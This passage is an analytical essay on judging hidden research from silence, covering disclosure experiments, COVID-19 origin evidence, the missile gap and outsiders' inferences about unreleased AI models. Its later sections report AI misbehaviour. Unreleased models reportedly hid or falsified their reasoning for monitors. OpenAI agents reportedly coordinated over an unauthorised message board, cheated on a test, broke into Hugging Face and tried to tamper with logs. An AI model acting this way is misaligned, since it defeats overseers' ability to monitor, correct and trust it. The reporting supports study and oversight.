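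The laboratories with the most valuable methods may also be the best run, and so have the most to lose by opening their files. The laboratories that refuse to disclose would then include some of the safest as well as the worst.

### An experiment on silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that people playing a simple game read too little into silence, contrary to the complaint by critics of worst-case thinking that people read too much into it.

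One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and decided whether to show it to the other, the receiver. The sender could not lie about the number. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. According to the theory, senders should show every number above 1, so a receiver who is shown nothing should guess 1.

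Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they weren't shown. A receiver who thinks silence carries no information would guess 3, the average of the five numbers. Senders who expect this gain by withholding a 1 or a 2. The withheld numbers then average 1.5, so the guess is on average 1.5 too high, on a scale from 1 to 5.

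Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to those beliefs. Unraveling failed, even though proof was free and every sender had it, because senders could count on receivers to be generous.

The misplaced trust appeared when receivers had no repeated feedback. People who regularly learn the withheld numbers have a chance to notice that they are usually low. A VoxEU article that cites the experiment suggests that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

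Diners at a restaurant that hides its hygiene rating may eventually learn how clean it is. Governments that suspect each other of secret weapons research rarely find out the truth, so they have little chance to correct themselves if they suspect too much or too little. They also start out more hostile than strangers in a laboratory game. The experiment shows that people can read too little into silence when there is no innocent reason for it, but not how they interpret silence when security, privacy or politics could explain it.

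### Two explanations for COVID-19

The best-known recent refusal to hand over evidence concerns the origin of COVID-19. Doctors identified the first known cases in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with markets that sold wild animals and laboratories that studied bat coronaviruses. The two main hypotheses are that an infected animal passed the virus to people and that someone caught it in a research accident, in a laboratory or while collecting viruses in the field.

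The WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) is a review of the evidence by an advisory group of 27 scientists. Much of the case for an animal origin comes from the Huanan market. Investigators identified 174 people in Wuhan who had fallen ill by the end of December 2019, and of those whose movements they knew, about a third had a link to the market. An unexpectedly large number of patients also lived near it, even after researchers excluded everyone with a known link. Genetic traces show that the market had sold several kinds of wildlife that might have carried the virus.

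However, no animal from the Huanan market tested positive for the virus. Of the early patients, 45% had not been to any market, and doctors may have found more cases near Huanan partly because they were looking there. An infected person could also have brought the virus to the market from elsewhere.

The case for an accident begins with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which collected and studied bat coronaviruses. Since 2012 or 2013, it had held a sample containing one of the closest known relatives of the pandemic virus, and it published that relative's nearly complete genome only in January 2020. According to CBS News' *Intelligence agencies unlikely to find origins of COVID-19 without cooperation from China*, American analysts also considered public information that the institute's safety practices were inadequate.

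That relative is too distant to be the source. It shares 96.1% of its genome with the pandemic virus, while American intelligence agencies expect a direct ancestor to share more than 99%. The 3.9% difference amounts to nearly 1,200 of the genome's roughly 30,000 letters. A virus from Laos is slightly closer, at 96.8%. The pandemic virus's spike protein doesn't establish where the virus came from either. It has a feature that the virus's known close relatives lack, but similar features occur naturally in other coronaviruses, and researchers have also added them in laboratories.

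The advisory group concluded that an animal origin is "the best supported hypothesis". It said it could neither prove nor rule out a laboratory accident because it lacked the information to assess one. It found no evidence to favour deliberate modification over natural evolution, and no new evidence for China's preferred explanation, that the virus arrived on frozen goods from abroad.

Some members were unhappy with this. Maria Guzman objected to evaluating a laboratory accident at all. Global News reported that one member had resigned and three others had asked the WHO to take their names off the report. Some virologists outside the group think public discussion already gives the laboratory hypothesis too much credit. *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), an article republished by the University of Sydney, criticizes "false balance" in the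 reporting.

### What China has not shared

When it released the report, WHO (2025) listed what it had requested from China and not received: hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold at markets in Wuhan, and information about work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. The 508 sequences come from people who were ill in January and February 2020. The advisory group wanted staff health records, safety audits and interviews from the laboratories. An international team that visited in 2021 received spoken assurances that staff followed the proper procedures, but did not inspect the laboratories.

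China disputes that it has been uncooperative. According to CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster, the National Health Commission said it had shared data and accused the advisory group of making "groundless requirements". In a white paper that April, the Chinese government had declared its part of the search finished. It wants similar investigations of laboratories in other countries.

Few of the conditions for unraveling hold here. China could release staff records, but foreign governments might suspect that someone had altered them, so a clean set would not prove much. Opening a state laboratory to foreign inspectors has political and security drawbacks whatever they find. Unraveling also requires that the silent party badly want outsiders to think well of it, but the Chinese government may care more about opinion at home.

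A government that refuses to disclose may not know the answer itself. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, which gives the US intelligence agencies' view, attributes China's resistance partly to its "own uncertainty about where an investigation could lead". This resembles Dye's case of an actor with no proof to give. The agencies also cited China's frustration that foreign governments were using the issue to apply political pressure. Either reason would lead a government to refuse even if it had no accident to hide.

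Reading each refusal as an admission also leads to a contradiction. China has withheld laboratory records, which on this reading would suggest that the virus came from a laboratory. It has also withheld details of the market animals, which would suggest that the virus came from the wildlife trade. At most one of these can explain how the first person caught it. The government has a reason to dislike both explanations, since either would place the start of the pandemic in China.

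Some withheld evidence has since come out. Chinese researchers took samples at the Huanan market in January 2020 but did not release important genetic data from them until 2023, after foreign scientists had found and analysed some of it. The data showed traces of wildlife, which if anything favoured the animal hypothesis. Someone who had assumed that China was hiding evidence of a laboratory leak would have been wrong about this batch.

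The ratio used earlier for secrecy also gives a rough idea of how much China's refusal to open its laboratories should count. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% probability that the virus came from a laboratory, and is certain that China would refuse if it had. If China would also refuse four times out of five when there had been no leak, the refusal raises the probability to 35%. To get to 50%, the observer would have to think that China would have opened its laboratories more than half the time if there had been no leak, which is hard to believe given its record with the market data.

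The WHO also asked American agencies for the material behind their reports on the pandemic, and the agencies did not provide it. The obvious explanation is that they were protecting intelligence sources. An observer in Beijing who wanted to assume the worst could dismiss that explanation as easily as Americans dismiss China's.

### What the missing data could show

A refusal can be weak evidence even when the files would be very informative. If health records showed that a laboratory worker had COVID-19 in November 2019, before the first known market cases, they would be strong evidence of an accident, partly because China would have no motive to invent them. Clean records would be weaker evidence against one, since China controls them. Animals or farm workers with antibodies from before the outbreak would be strong evidence that it came from the wildlife trade.

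Reports that staff at the Wuhan institute had gone to hospital in autumn 2019 prompted new calls for an investigation, but American analysts judged them "not diagnostic" of the pandemic's origin, according to CBS News. People go to hospital every autumn with other illnesses. A positive test on a stored blood sample would be much harder to attribute to another illness.

The 508 sequences might help scientists reconstruct how the virus spread and changed in early 2020. But the patients fell ill weeks after the first infections, which American intelligence agencies date to November 2019 at the latest. The sequences are unlikely to reveal who was infected first, or where, unless they include an unexpectedly old branch of the virus's family tree.

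Some data that China did share have the same limitation. Chinese scientists tested stored samples from 32,484 blood donors in Wuhan and found no antibodies from before the outbreak. Assuming the donors were typical of the city's 11 million people and the test never missed a past infection, there was only a 4% chance of this result if 1,100 people had already had the virus, but a 74% chance if 100 had. The survey makes a large early outbreak unlikely, but it provides little evidence about the few dozen infections that matter most for finding the source.

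### Divided intelligence agencies

The American agencies have reached different conclusions from the limited evidence. In 2021 four of them and the National Intelligence Council favoured an animal origin with low confidence, one favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and three could not choose. By 2023 the FBI and the Department of Energy both thought an accident more likely, for different reasons, while the CIA remained undecided. By January 2025 the CIA also favoured a laboratory leak, according to a New York Times headline listed in U.S. Right to Know's *Key articles on origins of Covid-19, gain-of-function research and biolabs*. The agency held that view with low confidence.

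In these reports, confidence describes the quality of the evidence. An agency that thinks a laboratory accident "most likely" with low confidence is choosing the better of two poorly supported explanations, and a few new facts could change its mind. Counting the agencies on each side is misleading because they share much of their information, so their views are not independent.

All the agencies concluded that China did not develop the virus as a biological weapon, the most alarming possibility, and almost all concluded that nobody had genetically engineered it. By 2023 they had found no direct evidence that any Wuhan laboratory had held the virus before the pandemic or had an accident. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) nevertheless presents a laboratory leak as the "true origins" of COVID-19, with far more certainty than the agencies expressed.

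In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released nearly 400 pages of records, including a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory in California. *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, an article by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, reports that Livermore's analysts found "all of the necessary conditions" for the accidental release of a modified virus at the Wuhan institute. The finding supports the premise that the institute could have caused the pandemic, but the analysts did not conclude that a release had happened.

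The Livermore analysts gave "equal weight" to three scenarios: a leak of a modified virus, a leak of a natural virus, and natural emergence. IANS (2026) described this as equal weight on laboratory and natural origins, but if the weights are probabilities, a laboratory leak gets two-thirds. That figure depends on how the analysts divided the possibilities. If they had split natural emergence into infection directly from a bat and infection through another animal, equal weights would have given a laboratory leak half.

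The release also drew attention to James Erdman, a CIA officer who told a Senate committee that between 2021 and 2023 managers had altered or buried analysts' findings in favour of a laboratory leak. The CIA called the testimony "dishonest political theater", and Erdman acknowledged that he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. If managers did override their analysts, the CIA's undecided position in 2023 was less informative than it looked, but outsiders would still not have the Wuhan records.

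The agencies issued no new joint conclusion after the June release, according to the South Asian Herald. Carlson (2026) reports in *Animal spillover?* that the debate flared up again in July, when the diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former head of the American infectious disease institute, became public. In a March 2020 email from the June release, an intelligence analyst urged colleagues to set "a very high threshold" before blaming laboratory modification. The analyst did not rule it out, but wrote that "we need to pin it down hard before we make this assessment".

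## What outsiders inferred about unreleased AI models

Outsiders may never see the records of the Wuhan laboratories, but AI companies eventually release most of their models, or at least describe what the models have done. People can therefore check their guesses about an unreleased model, often within a year.

### From released models to unreleased ones

Outsiders usually plot the test scores of released models against time and assume that a company's newest internal model lies farther along the same line. To decide how much farther, they need to know the delay between a company first having a capability and the public hearing of it. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a guess of three to nine months for the typical delay. GPT-4 fits this guess, since OpenAI finished training it in August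 2022 and announced it seven months later.

The hidden lead also depends on how fast the company is improving its models. If its pace has doubled, a six-month delay hides a year of progress at the old pace. The table gives the lead in months of progress at the old pace.

| Delay | Pace unchanged | Pace doubled | Pace tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 9 months | 9 | 18 | 27 |

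Assuming both the longest delay and the fastest pace gives a lead nine times the smallest estimate. Lin described this habit of stacking worst cases.

Outsiders can estimate the pace of AI progress from released models, but their estimates are always somewhat out of date. Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence in three of them that progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, without a lasting change of pace. Scores from Anthropic's internal models made that argument hard to maintain, but the scores did not come out until November 2026.

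Companies also publish figures about their own work, and outsiders can calculate from those. In a July note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working if their output of code had grown eightfold. One version of the calculation is:

speed-up = M^β

Here M is the growth in code output and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. With M at 8 and β at 50%, they work 2.83 times as fast. The true speed-up could be higher, because the formula counts only AI's help with code. It could also be lower, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. If half the new code is padding, M is 4 and the speed-up is 2. If three-quarters is padding, the speed-up is 1.4.

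Staff surveys are harder to use. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds sceptically to Anthropic's survey of how much Mythos helped its employees, asking what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether the survey measured how much Mythos helped or only recorded how employees felt about it.

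Computing budgets, hiring and leaks mostly show what a company could have, so they can show that a worst case is possible but not how likely it is. Budgets are the most useful because they limit the size of the model a company can train. They are growing quickly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But a budget doesn't show how well the company spent it. From Anthropic's overall supply of chips, an outsider could guess that training Mythos took around 10^27 operations, which was roughly on the industry's long-term trend, so the estimate gave no warning of a jump.

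Job advertisements show what a company is trying to do, but not whether it has succeeded. They will become less informative if AI does more of the research, because a company can then expand its research without advertising jobs. Leaks can reveal that a model exists. For example, leaked information indicated that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models above Anthropic's Opus line. This was a good reason to expect a better model, but it didn't show how much better the model would be.

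### The case that a company would hide its best system

The most alarming possibility is that a company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) and tells almost nobody. AI Futures Project uses the term for a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task.

An AI Futures Project essay argues that a company with AGI would first use it to speed up its own research. Its leaders would keep quiet for as long as they could, for fear of a public backlash, of competitors working harder to catch up, and of a government shutting them down. Fewer people would need to know than in earlier secret projects, such as Dragonfly, Google's planned censored search engine for China, because AI would do much of the work. The company might tell the White House, so that a whistleblower would find the president already on its side. A few dozen people could then end up deciding whether the system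 was safe.

This forecasts what companies would do and gives no evidence that any has done it. It does describe companies as having the ability, the motive and no witnesses, and a worst-case argument depends on all three.

Someone might leak the secret, as someone did with Dragonfly, but how likely that is depends on how many people know. In Grimes's model of secret-keeping, a group of 50 has only about a 1.2% chance of exposure in a year, even with the FBI leak rate, the highest of his three. People would also have to believe the leaker. The public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI, and might ignore an employee who announced the arrival of AGI without documents to prove it, as it largely ignored the NSA's critics before Snowden.

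Commercial pressure is a better reply for now. Training costs a great deal, and customers and investors are more willing to pay for a model they can use. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and a company would be reluctant to give up that growth. But it may not have to, because it can sell a weaker model and keep the strongest for its own research. Companies are therefore under much more pressure to release some model than to release their best one.

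A company that raises money from the public also has legal duties to disclose. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's filing for its share sale included the statement that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. A company planning to keep such acceleration secret would have had good reason to leave that statement out.

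The essay itself predicts that China's government would find out about a secret AGI project, as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while it was building the atomic bomb in secret from Congress. If so, secrecy would do little to keep the lead over China, and companies would have one less reason for it. But the American public would probably not learn about the project from Chinese spies, just as Congress did not learn about the bomb from Soviet ones.

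Secrecy could also fail if training AGI required millions of conversations with customers, because the company would then have to let them use it. The writer expects that training won't require this, but nobody outside the companies is in a good position to know.

### The Q* rumours

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying little more than that he had not been "consistently candid". Five days later, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Some people at OpenAI connected it with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could solve certain maths problems at primary school level. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge reported that the board had never received such a letter.

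Many people online concluded that OpenAI had built AGI, or was close to it, and that the board had tried to stop it. That would have explained why the board dismissed Sam Altman, but so would an ordinary falling-out between them. Q*'s reported ability to solve primary school maths problems was also modest, because GPT-4 could already solve most of them. Q* mattered only if its method would later work on much harder problems.

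Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed its Q* project Strawberry, and in September 2024 OpenAI released the result as o1, its first reasoning model. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 83% of the problems, while OpenAI's previous leading model solved 13%. Other companies soon built reasoning models too.

Readers who dismissed Q* as gossip missed a real advance. Those who thought it was AGI were further from the truth, since o1, which was open to any subscriber ten months after the rumours began, fell well short of that. They also seem to have been wrong about why the board dismissed Sam Altman. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a loss of trust rather than concerns about safety or the pace of development, though OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

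The best guess in November 2023 would have been that OpenAI had a promising method and would sell it within a year or so. An outsider could have inferred this from the trend and the usual delay before release, with the leak as a hint about which method it was.

### Models that companies held back

Companies now often announce what a model has done long before anyone else can use it. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level in the Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician, using an unreleased research version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

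A published proof is much better evidence than a rumour, because mathematicians can check it without seeing the model. It sets a minimum but no maximum for what the model can do, and companies choose which results to announce, so outsiders learn little about the model's other abilities, particularly any that would embarrass the company.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They also said that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading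 version of it for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Two dozen people are harder to dismiss than the handful behind the Q* story, and the Riemann proof supports what they said about the models' power. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI denied the account in its reply. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could delay releases.

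But the sources gave no test scores, so "far more powerful" could mean a few months of progress or a few years. They also did not say how many employees "many" meant, how often a model had escaped control, or under what conditions. Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to speak to a reporter, so two dozen of them cannot show what most of their colleagues think. An outsider can reasonably conclude that both companies have better models than they sell and that some of the staff are frightened of them, but cannot tell how dangerous the models are.

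Readers who assumed the worst were right that companies were keeping back models stronger than their public ones. The most extreme version of this suspicion was less accurate. Mills reported that no internal model had yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, the threshold that AI leaders have long predicted.

The article also gives a rough idea of how readily AI employees talk. Suppose that 25 of the sources worked for the two companies, which had 20,000 staff between them. If nobody else talked that year, the rate was 1,250 per million employees, about five times Grimes's FBI value. At that rate, a secret that thousands of employees knew would soon come out. But a group of 50 would have a 94% chance of keeping one for a year, so the article doesn't refute the argument that a very small project could stay hidden.

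### METR's access to Anthropic

The best way to test these inferences is for an outsider to look inside the company. METR had reviewed some of Anthropic's claims before, with limited access. In October 2025, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report, including an unredacted one. METR warned at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a company tried to game the review.

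In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly by the lack of public reports of Claude Opus 4.6 automating any key field. That lack of reports is good evidence because Anthropic had released the model and a great many people were using it, but it would be very weak evidence about an unreleased model.

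METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much greater access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about 15 interviews with employees from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and how much of any change was due to AI.

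The main measure that METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
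| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The overall judgement applies to tasks where someone can say exactly what is wanted and grade the result, and it may not carry over to more open-ended work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which leaves out that limit and the wide range.

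METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Outsiders who suspected that the jump at Mythos reflected a lasting change were closer to the truth than those who thought it might have come from an unusually large training run, after which progress would have slowed again.

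Most outside forecasts had been too low. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic and OpenAI had been warning publicly that AI was speeding up their research. On this point, believing the companies was more accurate than dismissing their warnings as advertising.

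Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used the doubling to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working. Models improve through more computing power and better software. If software normally supplies half the progress, it must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, and if it supplies two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model their speed has to rise by the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the software speed-up at two to three, which requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. The easiest improvements also run out sooner, so the required increase in researchers' speed may now be around tenfold.

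An outsider could have applied the same steps forwards in July. If researchers worked 2.83 times as fast, the figure from the code calculation, they would improve software about 1.7 times as fast and speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. This overall speedup is within METR's range but well below its central estimate, which may be partly because the calculation assumes AI helped only with code.

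*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because people had voted with emoji reactions on Slack.

### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

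METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is less than two, but a reader who saw only the public wording could as easily have imagined 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

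METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Readers who suspected that the August report understated the acceleration were therefore right, although the report was also right about the immediate danger. They would have gone too far if they had inferred from the understatement that Anthropic was hiding a catastrophe.

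### What METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing.

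METR saw the redacted evidence and had already taken it into account when it settled on a figure of about two. A reader who assumes the redactions hide the worst, as the unraveling model assumes about silence, and raises the figure is therefore counting that evidence twice. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That is a reason to be more confident in METR's conclusion, but not to replace it with a more alarming one. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

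Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and they have some reasons for caution. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

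Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion by then. A worst-case reader will suspect that safety got very little, and a trusting one will assume that the check was too much trouble, but the assessment doesn't show which is right.

A review with few redactions was not necessarily thorough. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it cut nothing. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report, so they had far less confidential information to reveal.

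### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the agents did it to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI then let in two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt to investigate, and they wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents had been using an unauthorised message board, although each was supposed to be in a separate, closed environment. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every exercise in the test. They then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

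OpenAI's first explanation was therefore incomplete. The agents could already cheat, and they spent much of their effort avoiding a penalty for it. An outsider who trusted the company would have known about the break-in but misunderstood the reason for it. Anyone who suspected that AI agents were misbehaving on a large scale inside the companies would have been right, though probably few would have guessed that this involved a message board with 1,200 users.

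Outsiders had a reasonable chance of hearing about the break-in because it had a victim outside OpenAI. The message board had no outside victim. It also doesn't fit the usual worst-case argument, in which a company has a motive for a harmful project and conceals it. OpenAI had not asked the agents to cooperate and gained nothing when they did, so asking what the company wanted would not have led anyone to the message board.

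The investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and focused on events between 7 and 13 July, according to beSpacific's copy of the report (2026). They could not question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had deactivated. Except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

One week at one company cannot show how common such behaviour is, but the behaviour is unlikely to be unique. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

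## Preparing for the worst and believing it

People often have to decide what to do about hidden research before they can find out what it is. They can prepare for the worst without believing it is happening.

Suppose the worst would cause a loss of L, and a precaution costing C would prevent all of it. If p is the probability that the worst is happening, doing nothing costs pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when pL is more than C, or:

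p > C/L

With C at 1 and L at 100, the threshold is 1%. Someone who puts p at 2% should prepare, because an average loss of 2 is worse than a certain loss of 1. The same person should still believe that the worst almost certainly isn't happening.

A probability of 2% doesn't justify every precaution. If the loss would be 100, a precaution that costs 10 needs a probability above 10%. One that costs 60 needs a probability above 60%, so only someone who thinks the worst is probable should take it. Invading Iraq therefore needed far stronger grounds than testing the Reedley vials, which a faint suspicion was enough to justify. The threshold also rises if the precaution is only partly effective. One that costs 1 but prevents only a quarter of the loss needs a probability above 4%.

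The formula also shows the harm in letting a planning assumption become a belief. At a probability of 2%, it is worth spending up to 2 to prevent a loss of 100. Someone who has come to treat the worst as a fact will spend up to 100 without any new evidence.

### Leaving the probability out

Maximin is a rule for choosing without estimating p. People who follow it compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome is a loss of 1 for someone who pays and 100 for someone who doesn't. Someone following maximin would therefore pay whether p is 50% or one in a billion, and would still pay if the precaution cost 99.

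In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020), a law professor at Harvard, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to leave people worse off. It is still tempting for hidden research, where p is usually unknown. Sunstein makes exceptions when the worst case is fairly probable, or so bad that even a small chance of it matters, though comparing costs and benefits may lead to the same choice in both cases. He also sees a case for maximin when very bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones, and under "Knightian uncertainty", where nobody can assign probabilities.

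Observers of hidden research seldom need an exact probability, even if they think they face Knightian uncertainty. An observer who can't say whether p is 5% or 40% still knows that it is above 1%, which is enough to justify the minor precaution. The difficult cases are those in which p could plausibly be on either side of the threshold. Sunstein (2024) describes the closing paragraphs of *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

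Precautions can also have worst cases. The strongest version of the precautionary principle requires governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that this version "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

A government that fears a rival's secret AI project may let the rival gain a decisive lead if it waits, or lose control of its own system if it hurries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Maximin ranks the two disasters only by how bad they are, so it gives no guidance if they are equally bad, even when one is far more likely.

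The precaution formula can take account of both. If the precaution itself causes a disaster of size M with probability q, it is worth taking when:

p > (C + qM)/L

With C at 1, both disasters at 100 and q at 10%, p has to be above 11% instead of 1%.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) does argue for precautions against catastrophe, partly because people sometimes underrate very large losses and because politicians tend to delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later.

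### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies turned a precautionary assumption about Soviet missiles into an estimate. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, between 1954 and early 1957 they expected the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then the Soviet Union tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In December the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 100 of the missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but it had four in 1961.

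The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. According to Garthoff, overestimating seemed the safer error because analysts thought an underestimate could bring "disaster and defeat", while an overestimate would only mean that the country had bought too much insurance.

This reasoning, which is the same as in the precaution formula, may justify buying missiles, but it doesn't justify raising the estimate of how many the other side has. The analysts could have given their best guess and let policymakers decide how much extra protection to buy. Garthoff notes that nobody directly asked whether policy should deal with the most likely threat or the most dangerous one.

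Safety margins can also multiply when they are hidden inside estimates. Suppose an analyst expects 100 missiles but, to be safe, reports 200. A planner who takes 200 as the best guess may double it again for safety and prepare for 400. The country then prepares for four times as many missiles as the analyst expects, although nobody chose a margin that large.

The missile gap fits Lin's point that thin information invites worst-case estimates. For a long period in 1958 and 1959, the Soviet Union stopped testing its intercontinental missile. The Air Force thought the missile worked and the Soviet Union was already deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had unsolved problems, and they were right. In June 1961 the Air Force still expected the Soviet Union to have up to 1,450 missiles by mid-1966. The Air Force would operate the American missiles built in response, so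 it had an interest in high estimates, though it may have believed them.

Satellite photographs ended the argument in 1961. Lin quotes President Lyndon Johnson as saying in 1967 that knowing the number of enemy missiles was worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme. Before the satellites, Johnson said, "We were building things that we didn't need to build."

The photographs also cast doubt on what Americans believed about Soviet aims. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, draws on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation. Ellsberg and his colleagues had assumed that the Soviet Union wanted the ability to destroy American forces in a surprise attack. But it could have built many more missiles in the years after its first test, and it hadn't. For Ellsberg, this "virtually demolished" the premise that Soviet leaders were pursuing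 world conquest as Hitler had.

### How the caveats disappear

An estimate can also become more alarming without anyone changing the number. An analyst might write that a country could have up to 500 missiles if it made a maximum effort and nothing went wrong. Someone summarizing the estimate might shorten this to "up to 500 missiles", and a politician might then say "500 missiles" in a speech. Each version is easier to remember than the last, but only the first includes the conditions for reaching 500.

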